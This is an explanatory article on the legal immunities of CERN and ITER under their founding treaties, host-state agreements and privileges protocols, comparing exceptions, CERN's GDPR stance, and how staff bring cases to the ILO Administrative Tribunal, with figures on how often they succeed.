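# The legal immunities of CERN and ITER, and who can hold them to account

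## What are CERN and ITER in law, and why do states give them immunity?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, operates a particle physics laboratory that straddles the French-Swiss border near Geneva. ITER is an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Both are intergovernmental organisations, which means that states created them by treaty and gave them their own legal personality. Both also have immunity, so with a few exceptions, national courts may not hear cases against them, police may not enter their premises without consent, and bailiffs may not seize their property. People and firms with a complaint against CERN or ITER therefore need another remedy, such as an international staff tribunal or arbitration, though some of them have no such remedy.

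### The two organisations

CERN is half a century older than ITER. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in Paris. Under Article II, the organisation does fundamental research, has "no concern with work for military requirements" and makes its results public. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, most recently Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025). The member states act through a Council in which each has one vote, however much it pays. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory and is its legal representative.

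CERN's laboratory was at first entirely on Swiss soil and spread into France in 1965. Switzerland and France are its host states, the states where an organisation has its site and whose tax office and labour inspectors would ordinarily oversee what happens there. Each has its own treaty with CERN, which sets out CERN's legal position in that country. Jean-Michel Favre, in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, calls the Swiss treaty of 1955 a headquarters agreement and the French treaty of 1965 a status agreement.

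ITER has fewer members, and most of them are very large. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community, a sister body of the European Union) signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The agreement lasts 35 years and can be extended by up to ten. The ITER Council must be unanimous on its most important decisions, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget and any decision to give up immunity. On most other matters, the members seek consensus and, if that fails, vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and Russia contributes 9.1%, according to an Armenian-language news report, mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում*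 (2026). The reactor is still being assembled. Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General, celebrated the arrival of the last section of its vacuum vessel in October 2026, according to OKDiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026).

France did not sign the agreement. Euratom signed for Europe, so under the agreement Euratom is the "Host Party" and France only the "Host State". Laetitia Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, explains that it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could bind France on immunities. French courts disregard immunities that France has not properly brought into its own law. France and the ITER Organization therefore signed a headquarters agreement in November 2007, which took effect in April 2008 after a vote in the French parliament.

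### What the terms mean

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The 1953 Convention gave CERN legal personality in all its member states, but for half a century only the host states had officially recognised its capacity to make contracts, own property and go to court. As a result, the CERN Pension Fund, which has no legal status of its own and depends on CERN's, found some investment markets hard to enter. Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, then CERN's Legal Counsel, gave this example in a 2007 interview, CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. A further treaty, CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), addressed this gap. It came into force in 2007 and covers the member states other than the two hosts, once they ratify it.

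Immunity from jurisdiction bars a court from hearing a case against the organisation, whatever the merits of the case. Suppose a caterer sues CERN in Geneva over an unpaid invoice. If CERN invokes its immunity, the judge has to dismiss the case without deciding whether CERN owes the money. Immunity from execution protects the organisation's property, so even if the caterer obtained a judgment, no bailiff could freeze CERN's bank account to collect on it.

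CERN's premises are inviolable under the Protocol, so state agents such as police need the Director-General's consent to enter and search an office. If there is a fire and no time to ask, the fire brigade may assume consent. CERN's documents are also inviolable, wherever they are and whoever holds them.

A waiver is a decision by the authorised body to give up immunity in a particular case. If a prosecutor wants to try a CERN engineer for something she did in the course of her work, the Director-General decides whether to waive her immunity. The Council decides whether to waive CERN's own immunity.

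Under the Protocol, CERN is immune from legal process only for its official activities, meaning those within its treaty purpose. The definition includes "activities of an administrative nature", such as ordering office chairs, so the restriction is weaker than it looks. The wording for ITER varies between texts. The ITER Organization's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, which every member except the United States signed alongside the founding agreement, refers to official activities only for taxes and customs duties and grants immunity from jurisdiction without using the term. According to Grammatico-Vidal, the French headquarters agreement ties immunity to acts that ITER performs in the course of its functions.

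The privileges attach to certain bodies and people rather than to the sites. As Grammatico-Vidal puts it, they "do not create a special territory". An electrician who works for a French subcontractor at the ITER site is subject to ordinary French law, even if the engineer beside him has immunity for her official acts.

### Immunity and liability

An organisation with immunity is still bound by the law. It can break the law, or owe somebody compensation, even if no court has the power to declare it. Similarly, a diplomat who parks across a fire exit has broken the rule, even though no court can fine him.

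Article 15 of the ITER Agreement covers damage that ITER causes outside any contract. Where ITER is liable under the relevant law, it "shall compensate appropriately or provide other remedies", but the same paragraph provides that this is not a waiver of immunity. If a crane on the site dropped its load on a neighbouring farmer's barn, ITER might well have a legal duty to pay for it. But if ITER denied fault or offered half the price, the farmer could not take the dispute to a French judge unless the ITER Council waived immunity. The Council, which is ITER's own governing body, must also unanimously approve the compensation arrangements, so it has a large say in what the farmer receives.

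A long history without adverse judgments in national courts is close to no evidence of good conduct for an organisation like CERN or ITER, because its immunity makes such judgments very unlikely. For a private company, the same history would be at least some evidence.

### The case for immunity

The ITER Organization says it has immunities so that no member or government can put pressure on it or control it. Gröniger-Voss made the same case for CERN in the CERN Bulletin. Without protection, she argued, each state in which CERN operates could choose whom to give a work permit, restrict the entry of staff and tax the organisation's income. Some of this had already happened. Border officials used to hold up CERN staff on assignment to suppliers abroad.

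Her examples are good, but they all concern administrators: border guards, permit offices and tax inspectors. Her only comment on courts was that immunity ensures "our independence from individual Member States". A judge could threaten that independence by ordering an accelerator to stop during a lawsuit or compelling CERN to hand over internal papers. Courts in different member states could also give contradictory orders on the same question. These risks are serious for a body whose staff may not take instructions from any government, but they apply to some lawsuits much more than others. An injunction against an experiment would put a national judge in charge of part of the scientific programme, whereas a judgment for three months' unpaid wages would only require CERN to pay the money owed.

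Another ground for immunity is equality among the members. Grammatico-Vidal, citing a memorandum of the United Nations legal service, notes that without such immunities the host would enjoy a dominant position over the other members. This argument has some force at CERN, where each member has one vote. If Swiss or French judges decided every dispute, two of the 25 members would have a second channel of influence that the others lack. The argument is weaker at ITER, where members are equal only when the Council needs unanimity. On other decisions, votes are weighted by financial contribution, and Europe contributes by far the most. Council decisions on safety and licensing also already require the agreement of Euratom as Host Party.

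ITER, however, offers a current example of why members might fear a host's power. The European Union has imposed extensive sanctions on Russia, but Russia remains a member of ITER, whose rules do not allow anyone to expel it, mitk.am reports. The ITER machine, in France, includes a Russian magnet coil and Russian heating equipment. If French authorities could seize ITER's property, Russia would have reason to worry about its contribution, and China or the United States would have the same reason in a future dispute.

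States also exempt these organisations from tax because few would join if the host could profit from the other members' contributions. Member states' contributions to CERN for 2026 come to CHF 1,232 million, according to CERN. Switzerland supplies 3.77% of this, about CHF 46.5 million, while the United Kingdom supplies 15.07%. If Switzerland taxed this income at 5%, it would collect about CHF 62 million, more than it had paid, at the expense of the other 24 member states.

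The argument against a host tax applies less easily to lawsuits, because damages move the members' money to somebody the organisation has harmed rather than into the host's treasury. ITER's founders evidently accepted paying damages, since under the ITER Agreement compensation is an operational cost, which the members fund together. The same argument does support protection against seizure, because a single creditor with a court order could otherwise halt work that all the members are paying for.

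### Functional necessity and the objection to it

Lawyers call the doctrine behind these arguments functional necessity. Under it, an organisation has only the immunities it needs to do its work independently. Article IX of CERN's Convention gives CERN the privileges and immunities, "if any", that it and its member states agree are necessary for its functions. The ITER Agreement uses nearly the same wording but omits "if any". Article 9 of Switzerland's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), on droit-bilingue.ch, applies the idea to individuals, whose privileges serve the organisation's work and confer no personal benefit.

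On paper, the doctrine limits immunity, but it does not clearly define what is necessary. If function determined immunity, one would expect a physics laboratory, a space agency and a fusion project to have visibly different immunities, yet they do not differ much. The CERN Courier (2004) described CERN's immunities as similar to those of other international organisations, and Grammatico-Vidal writes that ITER's in France follow usual practice, with adaptations to the project. Some of these adaptations are important, above all ITER's duty to obey French nuclear safety law. But the starting point seems to have been the customary set of immunities, and nobody had to show that a fusion project needs each one.

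CERN's own history raises a similar doubt, because it suggests that CERN could do without immunity from jurisdiction in most of its member states. When the CERN Bulletin asked how CERN had managed for fifty years without the Protocol, Gröniger-Voss replied that it did get by, "until the system broke". It broke because of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. Components for its 1,232 dipole magnets came from more than twenty firms in some ten countries and kept crossing borders, at great cost in tax and customs. She mentioned no lawsuit. The evidence is weak, though, because CERN did most of its work in the two countries where it had immunity all along.

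The test's vagueness matters more because the organisation itself decides whether to waive immunity in a particular case. The ITER Agreement requires a waiver only if the Council considers that immunity would impede the course of justice and that a waiver would harm neither the purpose of the immunity nor the interests of ITER and its members. The Council decides this unanimously, so any one of the seven members can block a waiver. CERN's Protocol imposes a comparable duty for the immunities of staff and state representatives. The Protocol allows the Council to waive CERN's own immunity but never requires it to. Gröniger-Voss described an even narrower approach in practice. She said that if CERN were asked to lift an employee's immunity in a criminal case, it would consider the request "solely from the perspective of the Organization's interest". She did not mention the course of justice,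 which comes first in the Protocol's own test.

Defenders of immunity can reasonably reply that if a French or Swiss judge could decide how much immunity CERN needs, that judge would hold the power over CERN that immunity exists to remove. They can also point out, as Gröniger-Voss did, that CERN does not operate in "some kind of legal vacuum", because the Protocol obliges it to settle disputes by other means. Some courts also impose their own limit on immunity, based on human rights law.

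The reply is an argument against letting national judges decide, but it leaves open the possibility of an international judge. CERN and the states that ratified the Protocol have already accepted international arbitration for disputes among themselves. Either side may take a disagreement over the meaning or application of the Protocol to a three-member tribunal, whose award is binding. If the first two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman, the President of the International Court of Justice appoints one. This procedure is open to a state that thinks CERN has claimed too much immunity, but not to a private party such as the caterer with the unpaid invoice.

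## What exactly do the agreements with Switzerland, France and other states exempt?

Whether CERN's immunity blocks a caterer's claim for an unpaid invoice depends partly on which country's court hears it. CERN's two host-state agreements and its 2004 Protocol protect much the same things but allow different exceptions. ITER's immunities also rest on three agreements and, in the United States, on an American statute.

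### CERN in Switzerland

In the oldest of these texts, the Swiss federal government granted CERN the immunities that international organisations usually have, as far as they need them for their functions (Conseil Fédéral Suisse, 1955). Article 6 is more specific and more generous. It shields CERN from every form of judicial action unless CERN's Council, or somebody to whom the Council has delegated the decision, formally waives the immunity. It also protects CERN's property from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference by a public authority, wherever the property is and whoever holds it, and lists no exceptions to this protection.

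Swiss officials may enter CERN's grounds and buildings only with the express consent of the Director-General or a representative. CERN's archives are also inviolable. CERN pays no federal, cantonal or communal tax on its movable property or on the buildings it owns and uses, but it does pay charges for public services, such as water.

The 1955 agreement leaves Switzerland two safeguards. Under Article 26, nothing in the agreement limits Switzerland's right to take precautions for its own security. France, Switzerland and CERN later cited this article as a basis for CERN's *Tripartite agreement* on radiation protection. Either side may also ask to revise the 1955 agreement and, if the talks fail, end it with two years' notice. In principle, Switzerland can therefore take back everything it granted. The threat is not very credible, because CERN's largest accelerator sits in a 27-kilometre ring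 under the border and cannot be moved, and Switzerland has good reason to want it to stay.

### CERN in France

France's 1965 agreement with CERN protected the organization only on the land it leased from France, at first 40 hectares next to the Swiss site. In 1971, France agreed to take part in a much larger accelerator and promised another 411 hectares. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that CERN had asked for a legal status that would hold throughout France. The French government also wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss regime. France and CERN therefore signed a revised agreement in 1972.

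By Taittinger's account, the revised text gives CERN immunity from jurisdiction and exempts it from customs duties, turnover taxes and property taxes. The site's inviolability is narrower than in Switzerland and covers only buildings, enclosed land and underground installations, so French gendarmes apparently don't need consent to enter unfenced land above an accelerator tunnel. The French Sénat has noted that a separate convention between France and Switzerland gives each country's authorities power over its own part of the site, with police operations as the main exception.

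France and CERN disagreed for decades about whether CERN's exemption from "all direct taxes" under the 1972 agreement covers the registration duty on buying a building. Pintat (2015) described the dispute to the Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*. In 1983, the French tax service told CERN that its Pension Fund would not owe the duty, and sixteen tax-free purchases followed. The service reversed its position in 1991, after new statutes had given the fund a legal personality separate from CERN's. But in 1997, the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILOAT), which normally hears staff complaints, ruled that the fund was legally part of CERN. In 2008, CERN bought two buildings in Paris and did not pay the EUR 1.2 million in duty.

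CERN and France settled the dispute by treaty in 2013, thirty years after the first letter. A French company that withheld EUR 1.2 million would probably have faced enforcement much sooner. CERN paid the duty and France agreed to offset it with a contribution, so the settlement cost CERN little. France also exempted future purchases of "official premises", a term that excludes canteens, housing and nurseries.

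### The Protocol in other states

The construction of the Large Hadron Collider prompted CERN's Protocol. The preamble cites a "substantial increase in the mobility of persons and goods" and the aim of equal treatment for CERN in all the member states, but does not name the collider.

The two host states were not among the first parties to the Protocol, and joining would change little for them, because under Article 22 a host-state agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the Protocol. Since then, Latvia's parliament has accepted the Protocol in *Par Latvijas Republikas pievienošanos Protokolam par Eiropas Kodolpētījumu organizācijas privilēģijām un imunitāti* (2021), and Slovenia has put it in the same act as CERN's founding Convention. The Protocol is also open to states that are not full members but have a cooperation or association agreement with CERN.

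In some countries, judges apply domestic legislation rather than the treaty. A judge in Edinburgh would apply *European Organization for Nuclear Research*, a schedule to a 2009 Scottish order, which restates CERN's immunities in nearly the same words as the treaty.

Articles 3 and 4 make CERN's premises and documents inviolable. The documents are protected even outside the building, so if police searched a Scottish magnet supplier, they would have to leave any drawings that belonged to CERN. CERN may not let its buildings become a refuge for anyone wanted for a crime.

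Article 5 gives CERN immunity from jurisdiction when it exercises its official activities, with four exceptions:

- The Council can waive the immunity in a particular case.
- Somebody who suffers damage in an accident with a CERN vehicle can sue, and the authorities can pursue a traffic offence.
- A party that has won an arbitration under the Protocol can ask a court to enforce the award.
- If CERN itself sues, the defendant can bring a counter-claim in the same proceedings, provided that it relates directly to CERN's claim.

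Only the first of these appears in the Swiss agreement. If a CERN van knocked down a cyclist in Edinburgh, she could sue CERN for her injuries. A cyclist in Geneva, where CERN vans are more common, could not, because the 1955 text has no such exception. She would need the Council to waive CERN's immunity, or have to accept whatever settlement CERN or an insurer offered.

CERN's property has its own, shorter list of exceptions. The Council can waive the protection, the authorities can hold property temporarily to prevent or investigate a vehicle accident, and a creditor of a CERN employee can attach the employee's salary after a final court decision. Arbitration awards are not on this list. If a Scottish machine shop wins an award against CERN, a court may hear its application for enforcement, but nothing in the article lets a bailiff take CERN's money afterwards. The shop could argue that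 a right to enforcement is worthless without seizure, and a judge might agree. However, the drafters wrote separate lists for courts and property, and they included awards only in the list for courts.

### CERN's duty to offer another procedure

CERN's immunity comes with a duty to provide other ways of settling disputes. vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, the law report of a contractors' case against CERN, describes this duty as the counterpart of immunity. The report also says that international organisations generally believe a waiver would conflict with their independence, "with rare exceptions". If so, the one exception in the Swiss agreement is of little use to most claimants, and the duty to offer another procedure matters much more.

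The Swiss agreement states this duty vaguely, without specifying a procedure. Article 24 requires CERN to make appropriate provision for the satisfactory settlement of disputes about contracts and other points of private law, and of disputes involving officials who still have immunity.

Article 16 of the Protocol requires CERN to put an arbitration clause in all its written contracts other than staff contracts. Either party can insist on arbitration unless both agree on another method. Staff disputes must go to ILOAT or another international administrative tribunal that CERN's Council has accepted. For damage outside any contract, CERN must provide an "appropriate" procedure of its choice that respects due process and aims at a "timely, fair, impartial and binding settlement".

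A supplier can therefore check its contract to see where a dispute will be decided. A neighbour whose well runs dry because of CERN's digging has no such contract, and depends on CERN to propose a procedure after the damage has happened. If CERN proposed none, it would be in breach of the Protocol, but the neighbour would have to persuade a state to take up the breach.

### ITER's three agreements

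Article 12 of ITER's founding agreement entitles the organization, in each member's territory, to the privileges and immunities it needs for its functions. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the three-month deadline for the Council's first session applied only if every party had reported that it had put these immunities into effect.

They had a reason to want protection in every member's territory, not just in France. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the members provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, mainly as components they procure themselves, and ITER has field teams in each member's territory to oversee the work.

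The second text is the 2006 agreement on privileges and immunities. According to the ITER Organization, Article 4 makes exceptions to immunity for an express waiver in a particular case, accidents and offences involving ITER's vehicles, the enforcement of arbitration awards and the attachment of an employee's salary. Counter-claims are not on the list. If ITER sued a supplier over a faulty weld, no clause would expressly allow the supplier to counter-claim for unpaid invoices. A court might still decide that an organisation that starts a lawsuit has to accept a counter-claim in the same case.

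ITER's creditors are better placed to seize property than CERN's. A creditor with an arbitration award can pursue ITER's assets, as can a traffic accident victim who brings a civil action. CERN's Protocol provides for neither. But the advantage may be theoretical, because under Article 23 ITER "may provide for arbitration" in its written contracts, whereas CERN must. A supplier whose ITER contract has no arbitration clause may never be able to obtain an award to enforce.

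The third text is the headquarters agreement with France, which, as ITER explains, "introduces these privileges and immunities into French law". The Sénat's *Accord entre le Gouvernement de la République française et l'Organisation internationale ITER* (2007) repeats the four exceptions almost word for word. It also exempts ITER's property purchases from registration duty, a point the older CERN agreement left open.

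The French text allows interim measures, such as an order freezing ITER's bank account until a tribunal has ruled, only if ITER expressly waives its immunity and the waiver is necessary to deal with a vehicle accident or to enforce an arbitration award. A supplier who feared that ITER would spend the disputed money before the ruling could therefore not have it frozen.

ITER waited about five months for this agreement to take effect. *Ordonnance 2022-533* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2022) has since made such waits easier for new organisations by letting the French government grant them immunities by decree for up to 24 months while a treaty is pending. The government can extend these immunities by up to 12 months if the parties have concluded the treaty but it is not yet in force.

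None of ITER's agreements has an equivalent of Article 16 of CERN's Protocol. The headquarters agreement obliges ITER to provide a way to settle disputes with its staff, and the founding agreement obliges it to compensate for damage it is liable for, but suppliers and neighbours have no general promise of a fair and binding procedure. CERN's treaty obligations to private claimants are stronger than ITER's, even though ITER's founders wrote their agreements two years after the Protocol and could have copied the article.

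### The United States

The United States is not a party to the 2006 agreement. According to the European Commission, it took no part when representatives of the other six members adopted the final report on the text in April 2006. The parties said in a joint declaration that the United States would protect ITER through its International Organizations Immunities Act, under which the president designates the organisations that qualify, and through other domestic law. President George W. Bush designated ITER in Executive Order 13451 in November 2007.

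The United States did sign the founding agreement, so it still owes ITER the immunities necessary for its functions. But American law, not the list in the 2006 agreement, determines what these are. Congress can amend the act, and American courts interpret it. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court's interpretation narrowed the immunity of international organisations. A supplier in Tennessee may therefore have a better chance of suing ITER at home than a supplier in Osaka.

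CERN has even less to rely on in the United States, which is not a member state and so has no obligation under the founding Convention to grant CERN anything. Unless the United States joins the Protocol, any immunity CERN has in American courts must come from American law.

### The main rules compared

| | CERN in Switzerland (1955) | CERN under the Protocol (2004) | ITER (2006 and 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
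| Courts | Immune, except after a waiver | Immune for official activities, except for waivers, vehicle accidents and offences, arbitration awards and counter-claims | Immune, except for waivers, vehicle accidents and offences, arbitration awards and attachment of staff salaries |
| Seizure of property | No listed exceptions | Exceptions for waivers, vehicle investigations and staff salaries | Exceptions for waivers, vehicle accident claims and arbitration awards |
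| Entry | Director-General's consent | Director-General's consent, presumed in a fire or other disaster | Director-General's consent, presumed in a fire and for certain safety inspections |
| Archives | Inviolable | Inviolable, wherever they are and whoever holds them | Inviolable, in France wherever they are |
| Tax | No tax on movable property or on buildings that CERN owns and uses | No direct tax or import duty; refunds on substantial purchases | No direct tax or import duty; relief on strictly necessary purchases |
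| Who can waive the organisation's immunity | The Council or its delegate | The Council | The Council, unanimously |

### CERN and the GDPR

CERN maintains that it does not have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Pintat counted about 2,600 staff and 8,000 visiting scientists at CERN in 2015. A company with thousands of scientists and a large site in France would certainly have to comply.

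CERN bases this position on its privileges and immunities under international law. It also cites guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of national data regulators, under which the GDPR does not affect the immunities of international organisations. For the same reason, CERN considers itself exempt from the standard contractual clauses, a model contract that European senders of personal data use to bind recipients outside the EU. A university in Bologna that sends its students' details to CERN is still subject to the GDPR, so it needs another legal basis for the transfer.

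CERN's conclusion goes further than the text of its Protocol. Articles 3 to 5 protect CERN's premises, papers and property and give it immunity from jurisdiction, but they do not exempt it from the content of the law. The immunity would stop a regulator from taking CERN to court, but the law could still apply. The guidelines, as CERN reports them, are consistent with either CERN being outside the GDPR altogether or CERN being subject to it without anyone being able to enforce it.

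CERN can fairly reply that several of its member states, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, do not belong to the EU and might reasonably object if EU legislation governed an organisation in which they have an equal vote. Article 14 of the Protocol obliges CERN to help the authorities secure compliance with laws on policing, public health, safety at work and the environment, but it does not mention data protection.

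For people whose data CERN holds, the main difference is who decides a dispute. Suppose a physicist in Lyon asks CERN to delete an old medical file and CERN refuses. If a French hospital refused, she could complain to the French data regulator and then go to court. At CERN, she can turn to the Data Privacy Adviser and the internal procedures. CERN bases its data rules on principles that its member states and the EU share, so the rules may well give her the same right to deletion, but CERN both wrote them and applies them. CERN also mentions arbitration "where necessary" in its statement, but doesn't explain who decides when it is necessary.

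## How does an employee bring a case against CERN or ITER, and how often does it succeed?

An employee who thinks that CERN or ITER has broken her contract cannot take the dispute to a French or Swiss labour court. She has to appeal inside the organisation first, and can then file a complaint with the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILOAT) in Geneva, whose ruling binds her employer. Few complainants win. *CERN's internal justice system and its reform*, a talk by Evrard and Salomon for CERN's Staff Association, reports that CERN personnel filed 102 complaints with the tribunal between 2014 and 2023, and that only three succeeded. The real odds are probably better, because mass filings inflate the total and some disputes end in a settlement.

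### The procedure at CERN

Suppose that on 1 March a CERN technician learns that her performance rating for the year is only "fair". She has 30 calendar days, until 31 March, to ask the Director-General for a review. The Director-General (in practice, usually the Director for Finance and Human Resources) then has 60 days to make a new decision, which replaces the old one. She can also skip the review and file an internal appeal within 60 days, by 30 April.

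The appeal goes to the Joint Advisory Appeals Board. The Director-General appoints one of its three members, the Staff Association appoints another, and these two choose the third. Both sides argue their case in confidence, the board can investigate as it sees fit, and the procedure can take six to twelve months. The board then makes a recommendation to the Director-General, who made the decision the technician is contesting and also makes the final decision inside CERN. The rating stays in force during the appeal.

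If the technician loses, she has 90 days to file with the ILOAT. An employee who asks for a review, then appeals, and takes all the time allowed at each stage can reach the tribunal 14 to 20 months after the original decision.

CERN's rules allow no internal appeal against some decisions, so complaints about them go directly to the tribunal. These decisions include dismissals during probation or for particularly serious misconduct, decisions that follow advice from CERN's disciplinary or disability boards, and the outcome of complaints about health insurance or personal data. A physicist who wants CERN to delete an old medical file can therefore ask an outside judge to review the outcome of her data complaint, if she is a member of the personnel.

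The Director-General can also allow a complainant to skip the appeal. CERN's *2023 Annual Report* on staff disputes describes two employees who asked to do this in June 2022, in a dispute over how CERN had calculated its budget for pay rises. The Director-General refused, and rejected their appeals eleven months later. They went to the tribunal in August 2023, and CERN expected a ruling in 2026.

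CERN's personnel includes visiting scientists with a contract of association, and several of them have filed complaints. Employees of CERN's contractors cannot use the complaints procedure and have to look for a remedy elsewhere.

### The procedure at ITER

ITER had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). They too must exhaust the internal procedures before going to the ILOAT, which the ITER Organization has recognised since 2009.

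ITER's internal appeal stage seems to offer staff less protection than CERN's. ITER's first staff regulations had an annex on an Appeals Board, but the ITER Council removed it in June 2008, according to the change log in the 2012 edition. That edition still provided for internal appeals and mediation, but unless another joint board had replaced the Appeals Board, ITER's administration reviewed its own decisions without advice from anyone the staff had chosen. ITER has revised the regulations many times since 2012 and may have changed this.

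An ITER employee whom the Director-General dismisses as a disciplinary measure can go directly to the tribunal. One man who did so received his dismissal letter on 18 July 2019 and filed his complaint on 17 October, one day after the 90-day deadline. In the ILOAT's *Judgment No. 4272* (2020), three judges took less than four weeks to dismiss the complaint as "clearly irreceivable", without considering why ITER had fired him.

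Any court system needs deadlines, and 90 days is not absurdly short. But missing the deadline left this man with no other legal option, whereas a worker who misses a deadline in a national system may still have another type of claim or another court to try.

### How the tribunal works

The League of Nations founded the tribunal in 1927 for its own officials, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) took it over in 1946. Its seven judges now hear staff cases from about 60 organisations, according to the encyclopedia article *Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*. By October 2025, the tribunal had given more than 5,100 judgments, including 1,117 in cases against the European Patent Office (EPO) and 126 in cases against CERN. ITER was not among the twenty most frequent defendants, so it was the defendant in at most 43.

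An organisation joins the ILO's tribunal by sending a declaration to the head of the ILO, whose Governing Body has to approve it. Under the tribunal's statute, employees can complain that their employer has broken the terms of their appointment or its own staff regulations, "in substance or in form". The judges therefore mostly apply rules that the employer wrote. According to *ILO Tribunal*, a critical article by USF, a federation of European civil service unions, they also apply human rights and general principles of law in some judgments but not in others.

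A CERN case from 2010 shows what an employee can achieve under these rules. In 2009, the tribunal had upheld CERN's policy on who gets a long-term contract. In 2010, it ruled for a man harmed by the same policy, because CERN had told him it would consider him for six posts and then considered him for only one. The judges relied on the principle that an authority must obey its own rules until it changes them. The CERN Staff Association's *Tu patere legem quam ipse fecisti* takes its title from the Latin maxim for this principle. The tribunal quashed the Director-General's decision and awarded the man compensation, but did not give him his job back.

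The procedure is almost entirely in writing. Complainants write in English or French and may represent themselves, though Conesa Legal, a law firm that handles such cases, advises them to hire a lawyer. USF reports that the tribunal has held no oral hearings since 1989. Witnesses can submit written statements, but the other side can't cross-examine them. The tribunal publishes its judgments in two batches a year, in winter and in July.

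The judges can annul a decision, send it back to the employer, award damages and legal costs, or order reinstatement. They do not grant interim relief, so they will not stop a dismissal while the case is pending. They also cannot enforce a judgment, and the employer's property is immune from seizure, so an employee who wins depends on the employer's willingness to pay.

Judgments are final, and neither side can appeal. The tribunal can review its own rulings, but two CERN employees who asked it to do so lost in July 2023. Until 2016, an organisation that thought the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction or made a fundamental procedural error could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides had to accept. Employees had no such right. The court criticised this inequality in a 2012 opinion, and the ILO abolished the procedure four years later.

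### How often do CERN employees win?

Evrard and Salomon count the cases at each stage from 2014 to 2023:

| Stage | Cases | Successes | Success rate | Rate without mass filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 30 | 3 | 10% | – |
| Internal appeal | 254 | 4 | 1.6% | 7% |
| Complaint to the ILOAT | 102 | 3 | 3% | 9% |

The rates of 7% and 9% appear in brackets without explanation. They fit if one leaves out the 198 appeals filed in 2020 and the 67 complaints filed in 2021. Leaving these out makes sense because a single dispute can produce dozens of cases. For example, when CERN replaced an annual tax certificate with a different document, 59 people complained to the tribunal. Later, 54 of them withdrew because CERN would apply a ruling in favour of the other five to everyone in the same position.

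Even the higher rates are a poor guide to an employee's chances because, as Evrard and Salomon warn, people have withdrawn some cases after confidential agreements. CERN's report for 2023 says that its personnel lodged seven internal appeals that year, none of which ended in a decision on the merits. The appellants withdrew six, two of them after an "amicable resolution", and CERN rejected the other because it concerned a decision by the French foreign ministry about number plates.

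One former research fellow brought five of the cases in the same report: three reviews, an internal appeal and a complaint to the tribunal. They were about compensation for untaken annual leave, travel costs, alleged harassment and a dismissal at the end of probation. CERN turned down two of the reviews. The other three cases ended amicably, presumably because CERN offered something. The statistics probably show no successes among the five.

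Another employee complained to the tribunal in July 2023 because CERN had refused to recognise a total disability. The tribunal suspended the case at the employee's request. CERN's disability board then reconsidered the matter and recommended recognition, and the Director-General agreed in July 2024. The employee got what the complaint had asked for, but the tribunal recorded only a withdrawal.

Complainants do somewhat better if one looks only at cases that the tribunal decided. CERN's *2024 Annual Report* on disputes lists seven judgments. The tribunal dismissed five of the complaints and upheld two in part:

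| Judgment | Issue | First filed | Decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4740 | Job classification | March 2021 | January 2024 | Dismissed |
| 4900 | Harassment investigation | January 2021 | July 2024 | Damages and costs |
| 4901 | Performance rating | February 2021 | July 2024 | Dismissed |
| 4902 | Performance rating | July 2021 | July 2024 | Dismissed |
| 4903 | Refusal of an indefinite contract | April 2020 | July 2024 | Dismissed |
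| 4904 | Refusal to recognise a disability | July 2021 | July 2024 | Dismissed |
| 4905 | Indemnity after an accident at work | November 2021 | July 2024 | Costs; CERN must decide again |

Seven judgments are a small sample. CERN's report for 2023 includes three more, all dismissals from July of that year. Over both years, complainants won at least something in two of ten judgments.

The two wins were also modest. In Judgment 4905, a former employee injured at work argued that CERN had set the indemnity rate for lasting physical damage too low, at 15%. The tribunal agreed that CERN had not properly followed its own rules for the calculation. After two years and eight months, it sent the case back to CERN's administration without setting a new rate.

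In Judgment 4900, a staff member challenged CERN's rejection of two internal appeals about alleged harassment. The first complaint reached the tribunal in January 2021. Complaints must be filed within 90 days of a rejection, so CERN must have rejected the related appeal in October 2020 or later. If that appeal took six to twelve months, it began between late 2019 and mid-2020, at least four years before the tribunal ruled in July 2024. The tribunal found flaws in CERN's investigation and awarded moral damages but did not order a new investigation, so the complainant never got a sound finding on whether the harassment had happened.

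### Is the system fair?

Evrard and Salomon find it "quite reassuring" that so few people use the procedures, and "quite concerning" that so few succeed. Excluding 2020, CERN personnel lodged about six internal appeals a year. The low number might mean that CERN treats its staff well and corrects obvious mistakes without a dispute, as Evrard and Salomon suggest. It might also mean that people do not think it worthwhile to appeal. An employee who hopes for an indefinite contract has a reason to avoid a dispute with the organisation that awards it.

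The low success rate is just as ambiguous, because CERN may settle the cases it expects to lose, leaving mostly weak ones. But Evrard and Salomon also point to problems unrelated to the strength of a case. They say that professional lawyers defend CERN at its appeals board hearings, while employees have no such help, and that cases are decided mainly on form rather than merits. The one-day delay in the ITER case is an extreme example of this at the tribunal.

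The lack of hearings probably matters more in harassment cases than in disputes about how to calculate an indemnity. Judges can usually decide an indemnity dispute from documents, which they can read just as well without a hearing. But a harassment case often depends on whether they believe the complainant or her supervisor, and that must be hard to decide from untested written statements.

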